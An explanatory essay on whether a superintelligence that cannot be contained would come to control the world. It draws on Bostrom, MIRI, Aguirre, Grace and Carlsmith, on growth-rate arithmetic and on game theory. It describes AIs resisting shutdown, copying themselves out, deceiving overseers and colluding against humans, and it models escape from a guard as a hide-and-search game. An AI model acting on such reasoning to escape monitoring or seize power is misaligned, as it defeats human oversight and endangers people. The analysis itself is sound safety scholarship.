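# Must a superintelligence control the world? Containment, power and the analogies with humans and microbes

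## What do containment, control and power mean here?

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans, and human organisations, at almost every cognitive task, from mathematics and engineering to planning and persuasion. No such system exists yet. Much of the writing about superintelligence asks what would happen if humans lost control of one. A common argument in this writing is that humans could not contain a superintelligence, and that it would therefore control everything.

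Few writers put it that bluntly, though some come close. Jakub Growiec's *On visions of a good future for humanity* (2026) describes an AI that out-thinks whole firms and societies as well as individuals, and could therefore take over all the key decisions about the course of civilisation and the fate of each human being. The essay *Precedents for the unprecedented* similarly argues from history that an agent that plans, persuades and coordinates better than humans gains the leverage to take crucial resources and institutions, leaving the weaker party with effectively no agency. Writers often don't argue for the step from superior ability to power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that they often imply that losing control of an AI leads to losing influence over the world, without making clear how.

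The question is less remote than it was a few years ago. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November for the evaluation group METR, reports that public models are quickly getting better at the skills needed for AI research, and that those skills are getting harder to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's AI agents, working unaided, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varies by type of work (79% at monitoring training runs, 25% at writing the code that serves models to users), and humans remain a core part of the research.

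On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they would rather give up superintelligence altogether than lose "humanity's control over its own future" to get it, and they asked other leading developers to commit to the same. They also warned that a system far beyond human understanding could be hard to control even if its makers had designed it to follow human intentions. In that statement, "control" means both holding a machine in check and steering the future, and someone could lose one kind of control while keeping the other.

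### Containment and escape

Containment means keeping a system's effects within limits that others have set, whatever the system tries. A limit that holds only because the system has not tested it does not count as containment.

Containment limits a system's effects, not just its location. A gang leader who runs his business from a cell on a smuggled phone is in custody, but the prison has not contained him. Similarly, an AI that talks an employee into wiring money abroad against the rules has broken containment, even if it never leaves its own servers. Containment also depends on which limit is meant. A system might break a rule against contacting the internet while a second barrier still keeps it away from the power grid.

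Escape means that containment has failed, whatever the system can do afterwards. A prisoner who can escape from any prison does not govern the country as a result, and he may spend his freedom in hiding. To govern, he would need followers, money and perhaps an army or an election victory, and his ability to escape provides none of these.

Someone clever enough to escape every prison might also be clever enough to win the election. But the argument that he would rule then rests on how clever he is and how far cleverness goes in politics. His escapes are at most a sign of that cleverness. Likewise, for a superintelligence, "we could not contain it" and "it would control everything" need separate support, even if very high intelligence would explain both.

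### Control, force and vetoes

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, humanity does not control the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. The winner of a fair lottery did not control the draw, because luck is not reliable. Nobody controls a journey faster than light, because physics forbids it. Controlling one thing may also not be enough to achieve the goal it serves. For example, a farmer with a good harvest will still go hungry if they cannot cook.

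"Reliably" is deliberately loose, because what counts as reliable depends on the setting. A teacher is in control of a class if the pupils settle down on an ordinary day. Arguments about superintelligence need a stricter notion, because they concern what happens when others resist as hard as they can. An agent can force an outcome if it has a strategy that brings the outcome about whatever everyone else does. This definition is exact enough to treat mathematically. The teacher cannot force silence, because one stubborn child can always shout, but she can force a low mark on a piece of homework if she alone decides the marks.

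Total control is the ability to force any possible outcome, so that nobody else can guarantee or block anything. A child alone with a doll's house has something like it, because she can put any doll in any room. If her brother arrives and can keep one doll in his pocket, she loses total control, however much bigger and cleverer she is. He has a veto, which is the ability to rule out at least one outcome whatever others do. Vetoes are common. For example, when two people own a house and both must sign to sell it, each can block a sale but can't force one.

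Taken literally, "it would control everything" is a very strong claim, because a single effective veto, held by anyone over any matter, would make it false. Refuting it is therefore little comfort, since humans might keep a veto over something trivial and lose their say in everything they care about.

Nearly all real control is partial, and it differs by domain. An airline pilot controls the aircraft and the tower decides when it may land, but neither controls the wind. Chin and colleagues add that control also varies by level and by who holds it. A shopkeeper whose supplier dictates her prices may still control whether the shop makes a profit, so losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. The same event can also leave one group in control and another without it. When a union calls a successful strike, the workers gain some control over the factory's output and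 the managers lose some.

For AI, this means that "have we lost control?" rarely has a yes-or-no answer. A system could control the world's computer networks but have much less control over farms or courts. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence is about how quickly control of one domain would lead to control of the others, which is an empirical question.

### Power-to and power-over

"Power" is similarly ambiguous. Power-to is the capacity to achieve a wide range of things, and power-over is the capacity to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales illustrates power-to with a researcher who finds a cure for cancer. She gains power-to because the discovery makes her rich, her patients gain it because they get their health back, and nobody has to lose. His example of power-over is a basketball coach who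 decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players need not be worse off either, since they consented and the coach is acting for their good. Bales reserves the word "domination" for illegitimate power-over, which always has a victim.

Bales shows that one argument for thinking that humans must lose power as AI systems gain it is invalid, because it changes the meaning of "power" halfway through. The argument starts from the standard reason for expecting AI systems to gather power, which is that money, computing capacity and energy help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire them. That is a claim about power-to. The argument then adds that whenever one party gains power another loses it, and concludes that humans must lose theirs. This added premise is true of domination but not of power-to.

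Bales describes several ways that power-to could still lead to harm. An AI might acquire scarce resources, leaving less for everyone else. It might use what it has gained to get power over people, to direct their labour or stop them from interfering. Or it might make the physical world less hospitable to humans, much as a person who poisons a forest determines what others can do there for generations. Showing that an AI has power-to does not establish that any of these would happen. Greater ability could even weaken the motive for power-over, since a system that does every job better than people has little use for their labour, and one that is strong enough has little to fear from their anger. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment would require extremely strong AI empowerment, and he considers the case for expecting that much speculative.

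Disempowerment means that humans lose power, whether or not any single agent gains total control. Chin and colleagues argue that AI can cause it through disruption alone, without gaining control of anything.

### Four claims that get run together

With these terms in hand, the inference from "uncontainable" to "all-controlling" turns out to pass through at least four claims about a superintelligence:

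1. It can get out.
2. It can defeat any one opponent.
3. It can prevent anyone from stopping it.
4. It can determine everything that happens.

People easily slide from one to the next, partly because "we couldn't control it" could loosely mean any of the first three. But in ordinary cases, each can hold without the next. A burglar who can get past any lock may lose every fistfight. The best boxer in the world can beat anyone who steps into the ring with him, but twenty people acting together can still hold him down. Being able to beat any one opponent is much weaker than being able to beat all of them at once, and the difference is large for AI because the opponents might include other AIs. Bales notes that people resisting a hostile system would use whatever AI they still controlled, and that in a world with several powerful systems they might ally with some against others.

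The last and widest gap is between an agent being unstoppable in pursuit of its own plan and controlling what happens outside that plan. An heiress with unlimited money and excellent lawyers might build the house she wants without anyone being able to stop her, but she would still have no say in what her neighbours believe or whom they marry.

That should not reassure anyone much. If an agent plans to kill a large number of people, being unstoppable is enough for it to succeed, even if it could not settle every other question. For safety, the third claim therefore matters more than the fourth, which is what "it would control everything" means.

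The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, belongs in this upper region. It means a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. A Monopoly player who owns most of the board and has built hotels on it is in a similar position, because the game is not over but the others can no longer realistically win. Whoever holds a decisive strategic advantage does not yet dominate the world, and might choose not to use the advantage.

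*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and to exert effective control over "major features of its domain", such as taxes and the allocation of territory. The closest familiar comparison is a stable national government within its own borders, which collects taxes and puts down rebellions but leaves people to make everyday choices, such as what to eat. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic and a self-enforcing moral code that everyone has adopted, so a singleton need not be a machine or a tyrant. He suggests that a superintelligent singleton might stay so far in the background that its inhabitants would hardly notice it in daily life.

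A singleton therefore satisfies the third claim but only part of the fourth. It can defeat every challenger and settle the large questions, but it may be unable or unwilling to settle the rest. Growiec's phrase "all key decisions" fits a singleton better than total control, and a singleton could do much of what people fear from a superintelligence without having total control.

Arguments about AI risk often make a separate, unstated assumption about how easily an AI could take over the world. Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* observes that the classic analyses rely heavily on the idea that AI systems could do this very easily and by many different paths. Without that assumption, an AI deciding whether to try faces much more complicated trade-offs, because it might fail. It might settle for something smaller, such as resisting shutdown, copying itself to outside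 computers or deceiving the people in charge of it. Any of these could defeat containment without giving the AI control of the world.

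## Why might a superintelligence end up controlling everything?

The argument has four steps. First, almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer threats, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to gather resources and remove threats, even if it hates no one and doesn't value power for its own sake. Second, a more capable system can do both faster. Third, its gains make it even more capable, which widens its lead. Fourth, it has a reason to get rid of any rival that could stop it. If this process continues to the end, one system controls everything and nobody can resist it.

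### Why power helps with almost any goal

Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals favour the same means. Its best-known advocates are Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Stuart Russell, who wrote the most widely used AI textbook, illustrates it with a machine whose only job is to fetch coffee. As *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) recounts, the machine can't fetch coffee if it is off, so even this errand gives it a reason to stop people from switching it off. Money is another such means, since someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants the world's largest stamp collection could both do a lot with a billion dollars.

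Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in 2021. They defined the power of a situation as its average value across a wide range of goals. They proved that, in a wide class of environments, the best strategy for a randomly chosen goal tends to lead to situations with more power.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tests how much this tells us about an agent whose goals nobody knows. He gives the agent goals at random, without favouring any outcome in advance, and counts one position as more powerful than another if it offers a larger set of gambles over outcomes. Survival gives the agent more power than death, because a living agent can do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it. Free information never makes the agent worse off, because it can ignore what it learns. Extra money or computing power usually helps too,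 though Tarsney considers that link more tenuous.

But this kind of ranking often gives no answer. In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent faces ten possible outcomes and can have either a veto or a boost. The veto rules out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The boost raises one outcome's chance to 3 in 12 and leaves the others at 1 in 12 each. An agent that dreads one outcome and accepts the rest should take the veto, because it then gets an acceptable outcome for certain instead of 11 times in 12. An agent that cares about a single outcome should take the boost, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance instead of 1 in 9. Without knowing the agent's goals, we can't say which option it would choose.

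An agent with absolute power, able to bring about any outcome for certain, would do at least as well as in any other position, whatever it wanted. Near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining such power. It may predict fairly little in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for that much power and have to give up other things, such as a quiet life, to pursue more. So an agent's motive for taking control of everything is strongest when it already has a good chance of succeeding, and the argument that a superintelligence would do so depends mostly on claims about its capability.

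An agent can also find power useful without pursuing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, remarks that he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe requires AI systems to seek so much power that humanity would be permanently disempowered, which is a much stronger claim than that they would seek some power.

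Defenders of the argument usually fill this gap by pointing to misalignment, meaning that an AI's goals differ from those its makers intended. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely. In one experiment he cites, an agent trained to open chests with keys also learned to collect keys for their own sake, and it ignored the chests in places with many keys. But he points out that misalignment can be slight, as in a system that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea. He also doubts that the failures of very simple systems show how systems with a broad understanding of human morality would behave. When he gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

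That refusal is weak evidence about a system that could actually take over. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that an AI can pass an ethics test without having the values the test is meant to detect, and that no test in a toy setting reproduces a real opportunity to seize power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* adds that punishing visible power-seeking could teach a system to seek power discreetly.

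This does not prove that powerful systems would be ruthless. If we can learn little from good behaviour in safe settings, the case for expecting ruthlessness has to rest on theory, which supports a tendency towards it but does not establish how strong that tendency is.

### How a lead could feed on itself

The essay from MIRI pictures superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. They would do nearly 200 years of thinking every week. The essay compares fighting them to an 11th-century army fighting a 21st-century one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects lower speeds. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes millions of copies of one model, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

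Thinking is only part of making things, so faster thinking would not speed up the whole process by the same factor. MIRI concedes that a car that goes 100 times faster would not let you do your shopping 100 times faster, because of traffic and the time you spend in the shop. But it argues that fast thinkers would run fewer tests, as designers of space probes do, and would favour tiny machines or engineered microbes because they could experiment and build quickly with them.

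Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks that people who imagine one clever machine outstripping the world are confusing an individual's abilities with a society's. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century. A single AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would also make only a limited difference to a project of that size. Grace therefore thinks that the total amount of AI thinking matters, along with how much of it serves the systems' own goals. She accepts that AI systems as capable together as a million human civilisations could probably take over. Amodei's millions of fast copies fall between these cases, far short of a million civilisations but well beyond a single genius.

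The lead can grow only if AI also helps to make better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good called the extreme version of this an intelligence explosion. Grace objected in 2022 that feedback loops can be slow, since technology has long helped to improve technology without causing an explosion. OpenAI's own agents now do much of its research, so the loop already exists, but this doesn't show how fast it will run.

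We can at least calculate how much the speed of growth matters. Suppose that one bloc's resources grow faster than everyone else's by d a year, with continuous compounding. The ratio of its resources to theirs then rises by a factor of e^d each year. For the bloc to go from 1% of all resources to 99%, this ratio has to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.2, so this takes about 9.2/d years.

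| Extra growth a year (d) | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 460 | 919 |
| 0.05 | 92 | 184 |
| 0.20 | 23 | 46 |
| 1.00 | 4.6 | 9.2 |

If the growth rates differed by 0.05 a year, about the gap between a booming economy and a stagnant one, the takeover would last through several generations of politicians, any of whom could act against it. If they differed by 1.0, it would take about eight years.

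A bloc's small starting share protects the rest of the world less than one might expect. A bloc that starts with 0.01% of resources instead of 1% needs only 50% more time (13.8/d years). Whether the lead lasts matters much more. If d starts at 1.0 but halves every two years as others copy the bloc's methods, the bloc climbs from 1% to about 15% and gets no further.

In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread. A small group with a valuable invention normally makes more by selling or leasing it to the world than by keeping it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same reckoning,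 a team with a hundred billion dollars would need a hundredfold jump.

### Is a slight advantage enough?

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that, even without an intelligence explosion, an AI that made decisions slightly more consistently than any combination of humans opposing it would take all their power within a fairly short time. Its example is a team video game with player ratings from 0 to about 14,000. Each extra 1,500 points triples a player's odds of winning, so a top player in an otherwise average game has eight triplings, or odds of 6,561 to 1.

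This is a poor example of a slight advantage, since the top player is about 12,000 points above the average. A player with a 1,500-point lead wins only three games in four. The essay also defines intelligence as the ability to choose what happens despite opposition. By that definition, anything more intelligent than all humans together gets its way, but it is still unclear whether a system that is much better than humans at cognitive tasks has that ability.

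A better argument is that even a tiny advantage can win everything if it is used enough times. Suppose a gambler has 100 of the 10,000 chips in a casino, bets one chip at a time and wins 51% of the bets. If nobody ever stops playing, he ends up with every chip about 98% of the time. But this takes roughly half a million bets, and if he stakes as much as he can each time, his chance of winning everything drops to about 1%. An AI's real opponents could also stop playing, change the rules or shut it out. A slight superiority is therefore most dangerous where an AI can compete in very many small contests that nobody thinks worth stopping, as in trading or advertising. It would help much less in a single bid for world domination.

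A large share of resources also does not guarantee control. A woman who owned 99% of a country's wealth could still go to prison if the police and the courts were against her. If a superintelligence owned 99% of the wealth, the remaining 1% might include its off switch or a nuclear weapon. But a reader of Grace's guide pointed out to Christiano that a project could gain a decisive advantage with a small part of the economy if it was the right part, such as the armed forces, and could steal what it did not make. Christiano replied that he would sooner expect governments to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than expect the firm to rob the world without serious repercussions. AI systems are at a further disadvantage for now because the proceeds of their work generally go to their owners.

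### From a decisive lead to a singleton

Bostrom's 2014 argument is about how far the leading AI project will be ahead of the next one. According to Grace's guide, he notes that leading technological projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of their followers. Whether such a lead would be decisive depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. A project six months behind would have about 70% of the leader's capability if capability doubled every year, but less than 2% if it doubled every month. A fast transition could turn an ordinary lead into a decisive strategic advantage, and Bostrom argues that the leader could then use its superior technology to keep others from catching up.

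It might choose not to. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not conquer the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* relays Bostrom's three reasons for thinking that an AI in a similar position might act differently:

- **Risk.** Few people would bet everything they own on a coin toss for double or nothing, and governments are similarly careful with their territory. An AI might not be.
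- **Unity.** A human faction that seizes power has to worry about splits in its own ranks. A single AI would not.
- **Cost.** A nuclear first strike would have killed vast numbers of people. A superintelligence might be able to disarm every other country without killing anyone.

The Americans may never have had a decisive advantage, which weakens the comparison. Another reader of Grace's guide observed that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so losing a few cities might not have defeated it.

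MIRI argues that humans threaten any superintelligence, if only because they could build a second one with different goals. A superintelligence with an easy way to remove all its rivals permanently is therefore likely to use it. It could prepare many plans at once, and only one would have to work. People might also die as a by-product. MIRI suggests that an AI that built self-replicating machinery fast enough could produce enough waste and heat to make the Earth uninhabitable within months. MIRI concludes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction.

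Many who argue this way also think the outcome would be permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought in which nobody could ever regain control of a misaligned superintelligence or change its goals, and quotes Bostrom saying so. Bostrom also suggests that a singleton with good enough surveillance and security technology might last forever. He considers it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form one. Part of his reasoning is unrelated to AI, since it rests on the tendency of human societies to merge into larger units, from bands to states to international bodies. He adds that wider use of cryptography could work against this trend by making some kinds of central control harder.

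*Superintelligence 8*, the next instalment of the same guide, summarises Bostrom's estimate that human intelligence would be enough for a patient singleton without opponents to spread through much of the accessible universe. If he is right, the hard part of controlling a great deal is getting rid of opponents, and intelligence matters less once they are gone.

### Could power pass to AI without a fight?

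Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, argues that a superintelligence could end up in control without anyone seizing power. His *Control Inversion* (2025) defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He thinks this would be essentially unattainable with a superintelligence. If its goals conflicted with ours, we would face a faster and better strategist. Even if they didn't, it would think too fast and too deeply for our control to mean much. Companies in a race also have strong reasons to delegate more and more to it.

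His main illustration is a chief executive whose company runs fifty times faster than she does. Each time she sleeps for eight hours, more than two weeks pass for her staff. They mean well but can't wait for her, so they find ways to route decisions around her until the company runs itself. Anthropic's Jack Clark, who describes the example in his newsletter, *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025), finds it quite persuasive.

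The analogy makes a strong case that the chief executive would lose control. It gives much less reason to think that anyone would gain all of it, since in a real company her power would pass to dozens of managers who disagree about how to use it. In the *Executive summary* of Keep the Future Human, an earlier essay also from 2025, Aguirre warns, among other things, that AI systems run by a handful of giant companies could absorb much of social and economic life. That would be an extreme concentration of power, but it would not put a single controller in charge. He also presents the outcome as avoidable. He argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, and that very capable tools lacking one of the three could stay under human control.

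### Would taking over be worth the trouble?

Grace objects to the whole picture. She would like some good romance, but she doesn't think taking over the universe is the best way to get it. Having the universe would probably help, but trying to take it over would be extremely difficult and use enormous resources. The same is true for practically every human goal. She asks why AI goals should be different, and how much easier a takeover would have to become before it changed from a laughable plan to the obvious best one.

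Suppose that, by an AI's own goals, a successful takeover scores 1, a failed one scores 0, and cooperating with people has an expected score of c. If the AI cares only about its expected score, it should attempt a takeover when its chance of success is greater than c. (Damage done in the attempt raises this threshold, because a successful takeover then scores less than 1.) An AI that wants to run a profitable chain of bakeries might get 0.95 by cooperating, so it should attempt a takeover only if it is more than 95% sure of winning. An AI that wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with bakeries would get almost nothing by cooperating, so even a small chance of success might be worth taking.

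The kind of goal an AI has therefore matters as much as the difficulty of the takeover. Goals that can be completed, or that concern only the near future, give much weaker reasons for conquest. Grace gives the example of a player who mainly wants to win the timed chess game in front of her, and who should not spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess-playing. People rarely plan a century ahead, so Grace doubts that companies would gain much by training AI to do so, though she allows that long-term goals might arise by accident. She also doubts that useful systems need to be relentless. An AI could be good at making Walmart profitable without ever looking for strange new ways to profit, such as manipulating everybody's brain.

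MIRI disagrees on this last point. In its view, succeeding at long and difficult projects takes a stubborn habit of working around every obstacle, including people who object to the project. Developers are trying hard to build systems that can finish such projects, so they are selecting for this habit whether they mean to or not. It is plausible that this would make the systems persistent. The argument is less convincing about how broad their goals would be, since a person can be relentless about finishing a bridge on time and have no further ambitions.

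The more general reply to Grace is that takeover becomes easier and less risky as capability rises. A takeover that would be absurd for a person to attempt might be easy for a system that could disarm its opponents at little risk, and for a capable enough system it might be easier than negotiating with eight billion people. This is reasonable, but cooperation would probably become more rewarding too, because people would pay a great deal for what such a system could do. MIRI doubts that this would last. It points out that people stopped employing horses once they had cars, and argues that an AI that could do every job better than humans would have little reason to keep trading with them. As capability grows, the gains from cooperation, which a takeover would have to beat, may therefore rise for a while and then fall sharply.

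### Would several AIs hold each other in check?

If one AI has a reason to remove its rivals, the others have a reason to stop it. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that groups of mutually powerful agents often settle into arrangements other than conquest or extermination. In a 2007 talk at Stanford, Omohundro proposed that because humans would probably be too slow to monitor advanced AIs, the AIs could monitor one another under a constitution that each had an interest in enforcing. Countries might also help keep the balance. Aguirre expects that major powers would act if an adversary were building something that could give it a decisive advantage.

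A balance of this kind requires rivals that exist at the same time and are roughly equal in power. Bostrom's fast scenario doesn't meet these conditions, because the leader gets far ahead before any rival appears.

Rival AIs might also combine. Suppose that two equally strong AIs could fight for all the world's resources, and that a war would destroy 30% of those resources. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining 70%, so each expects to get 35%. If they divide everything peacefully, each gets 50%, so both do better with a deal. Unless humans have something to offer or some way to make trouble, a deal that leaves them out is better still for both AIs. Rivalry between AIs therefore protects people only as long as some AI values them, needs them or fears what they could do for the other side.

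AIs might also make such deals more easily than people do. Grace guesses that they would coordinate better than humans. Copies of one model could also have very similar goals and reasoning. Bostrom counts a world of separate agents as a singleton if they all come to share the same values and act on them, so a million AIs could amount to one controlling power without any of them conquering the others.

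But a million copies of a model might not work as a team. Grace's guide notes that the copies could together outdo humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different people would be using them for different purposes. One copy might run a hospital while another helps the hospital's creditors sue it. It would matter whether the copies care about some shared outcome or only about their own assignments, and arguments from instrumental convergence can't settle that.

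A victorious AI would not have to eliminate every other AI. Readers of Grace's guide suggested that the victor could limit the others' power, and that some might survive unnoticed for thousands of years anyway.

### Which premises does the conclusion need?

For one superintelligence to end up controlling everything, all of the following would have to be true:

1. It has goals that near-total power would serve much better than cooperation would, and no other values that hold it back.
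2. Its lead grows faster than others can copy, regulate or sabotage it.
3. Better thinking gives it an advantage in whatever decides the conflict, such as factories, weapons or people's willingness to obey.
4. No rival or coalition, human or AI, can stop it.
5. Once nobody can stop it, it can determine every outcome.

The predictions of catastrophe don't require one superintelligence to control everything. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) sets out a chain of premises in which AI systems seek power in ways that cause, for instance, more than a trillion dollars of damage, and together permanently disempower practically all of humanity. Carlsmith counts the combined effect of their power-seeking, so many systems could cause this without any one of them defeating the rest. Aguirre's argument can work without much of the first premise, because people might hand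 power to systems that never sought it.

Bostrom, MIRI and Aguirre all give reasons to believe something like the second and third premises, and Bostrom and MIRI also defend the fourth, but none of them argues for the fifth. Bostrom's singleton only has to control the major features of its domain, and MIRI's superintelligence could wipe out humanity and still be unable to achieve most of what it might want.

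## If an AI cannot be contained, does it follow that it controls everything?

Game theorists have a precise way to test whether an AI that nobody can contain could determine every outcome. It may seem obvious that it could, because if nobody can contain an AI, it seems that nobody can stop it from doing anything.

### What a player can force

The economists Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg introduced effectivity functions in their 1982 paper *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory* to describe the power of groups in a committee to block outcomes. An effectivity function lists, for every group of players, the sets of outcomes that the group can force. A group can force a set if its members have a joint plan that guarantees an outcome in that set, whatever everyone else does. Forcing a set is the same as ruling out every outcome outside it.

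The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) uses the early European Economic Community as an example. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each in its Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. The three large countries together could pass or reject any proposal. France and Belgium could not pass a proposal by themselves, but they could block one because the other four countries had only 11 votes. Luxembourg's vote never mattered, because the other countries all had even numbers of votes and so could never be exactly one short of 12.

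In *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, the logician Marc Pauly turned this idea into a formal language for proving general facts about power. For example, two opposing groups can never force contradictory outcomes.

Suppose a guard is trying to contain an AI. She can force containment if she has a plan that keeps the AI in, whatever it does. If she has no such plan, she can't be sure of containing it. To conclude that the AI controls everything, we would also have to show that it can force its own escape and that being able to escape would let it force everything else.

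### If the guard can't be sure of winning, can the AI?

In 1913 Ernst Zermelo published a theorem, now named after him, that in chess either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. *On Zermelo's theorem* (Amir and Evstigneev, 2016) extends this result to every game in which two players take turns, see each other's moves and stop after a limited number of moves. An escape game has no draws, because the AI ends up either in or out. So if the guard and the AI play a game of this kind, one of them can force a win.

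The proof follows from what "the guard can force containment" means. There is a first move for the guard such that, for every reply by the AI, there is a second move for the guard such that, for every reply to that, and so on to the end, the AI stays in. Negating this swaps "there is" and "for every", so for every first move by the guard there is a reply by the AI such that, for every second move by the guard, there is another reply, and so on to the end, and the AI gets out. The AI therefore has a winning plan, which is to make the right reply each time. For example, if the guard locks one of two doors and the AI can see which, it leaves by the other.

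But the AI usually can't see everything the guard does. It may not know which of its messages she will read or which network cable she is monitoring, and she may not know what it is about to try. Suppose a building has n exits. The guard chooses one to watch and the AI chooses one to leave by, without either knowing the other's choice. The AI gets out unless they choose the same exit.

If there are at least two exits, the guard can't guarantee containment, because the AI might pick an exit she isn't watching. The AI can't guarantee escape either, because she might be watching the exit it picks. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, calls this full inability, meaning that a player can guarantee neither a result nor its opposite. With two exits, the game is the same as Matching Pennies, in which two people each show a coin and one of them wins if the coins match. Neither can be sure of winning.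 So even if we can't be sure of containing an AI, it doesn't follow that the AI can be sure of escaping.

This is little comfort if the AI is very likely to get out. With ten exits, the AI can choose one by rolling a fair ten-sided die. Whichever exit the guard watches, the AI picks it only one time in ten, so it escapes with probability 9/10. The guard can keep that probability from going any higher by choosing which exit to watch in the same way. With n exits, the chance of escape is (n − 1)/n, which is 1/2 for two exits.

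Creasey (2022), in *Two hide-search games with rapid strategies for multiple parallel searches*, solves a more general version of this game, in which the searcher can check several places at once. When every exit is equally good and the guard can watch Y of them, the chance of escape is (n − Y)/n:

| Exits | Exits watched | Chance of escape |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 in 10 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 in 10 |
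| 10,000 | 9,990 | 1 in 1,000 |

Some exits may be worth more to an AI than others. In Creasey's example, Alice and Bob each pick a number from 1 to 10. If the numbers differ, Bob pays Alice her number in dollars, and if they match, she pays him ten dollars. When both play as well as possible, neither picks a number below 5, and Alice wins about $4.44 a game on average. Bob picks 10 more than a quarter of the time and 5 less than 4% of the time. A guard should likewise concentrate on the exits that are most valuable to the AI. The guard can leave the least valuable ones open, because an AI that plays well would gain more on average by trying a better exit, even if it might be guarded.

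John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that this kind of balance is general. In any game between two players with exactly opposed interests and a finite number of options, there is one number that the first player can guarantee on average by randomising, and that the second can stop the first from exceeding. Here that number is the AI's chance of escape. If the guard can't force containment, it must be greater than zero. (If she could randomise among plans and bring the chance down to zero, each plan she might pick would have to work every time, so she could simply use one of them.)

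So only a weaker form of the inference's first step holds. If the guard can't guarantee containment, the AI can guarantee itself some chance of escape, but that chance could be one in a thousand or less. It also depends on how many tries the AI gets. With two exits and a new attempt every day, the AI has over a 99.9% chance of getting out within ten days, but only a 50% chance if the guard deletes it the first time she catches it.

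### What does escape let an AI force?

Suppose, though, that an AI can force its escape. Imagine that events could go in five ways:

1. The AI stays contained.
2. It gets out, and engineers delete it within the hour.
3. It gets out and hides on rented computers.
4. It gets out and becomes rich.
5. It gets out and rules the world.

An AI that can force an escape can make sure that one of the last four outcomes happens. It can then also force any larger set that includes those four, since a plan that guarantees one of four outcomes also guarantees one of five. Game theorists call this property monotonicity. It doesn't follow that the AI can force a smaller set. A guest who can always leave a party can make sure that she is somewhere else at midnight, but not that she is at home in bed, because there may be no taxis.

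Five outcomes can be grouped into 31 sets, from single outcomes up to all five. An agent with total control can force the outcome to fall within any set it chooses. An AI that can force only its own escape can do this for two sets, "anything but contained" and "anything at all". The second is guaranteed whatever anyone does, so the AI's only power is a veto over its own containment.

A superintelligence could presumably force other outcomes as well. But being able to force either of two outcomes doesn't always mean being able to force both. Someone with one free evening can see a film or go to a concert, but may not have time to do both. So a long list of things that a superintelligence could do individually doesn't show that it could do all of them together.

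### One veto is enough to rule out total control

If an agent has total control, nobody else has a veto. Suppose an AI has total control, but someone else can veto moving the world's capital to Reykjavik. Then the AI has a plan that moves the capital there whatever anyone else does, and the other person has a plan that keeps it out of Reykjavik whatever the AI does. If both carried out their plans, the capital would be both in Reykjavik and not in Reykjavik, which is impossible, so they can't both have these powers.

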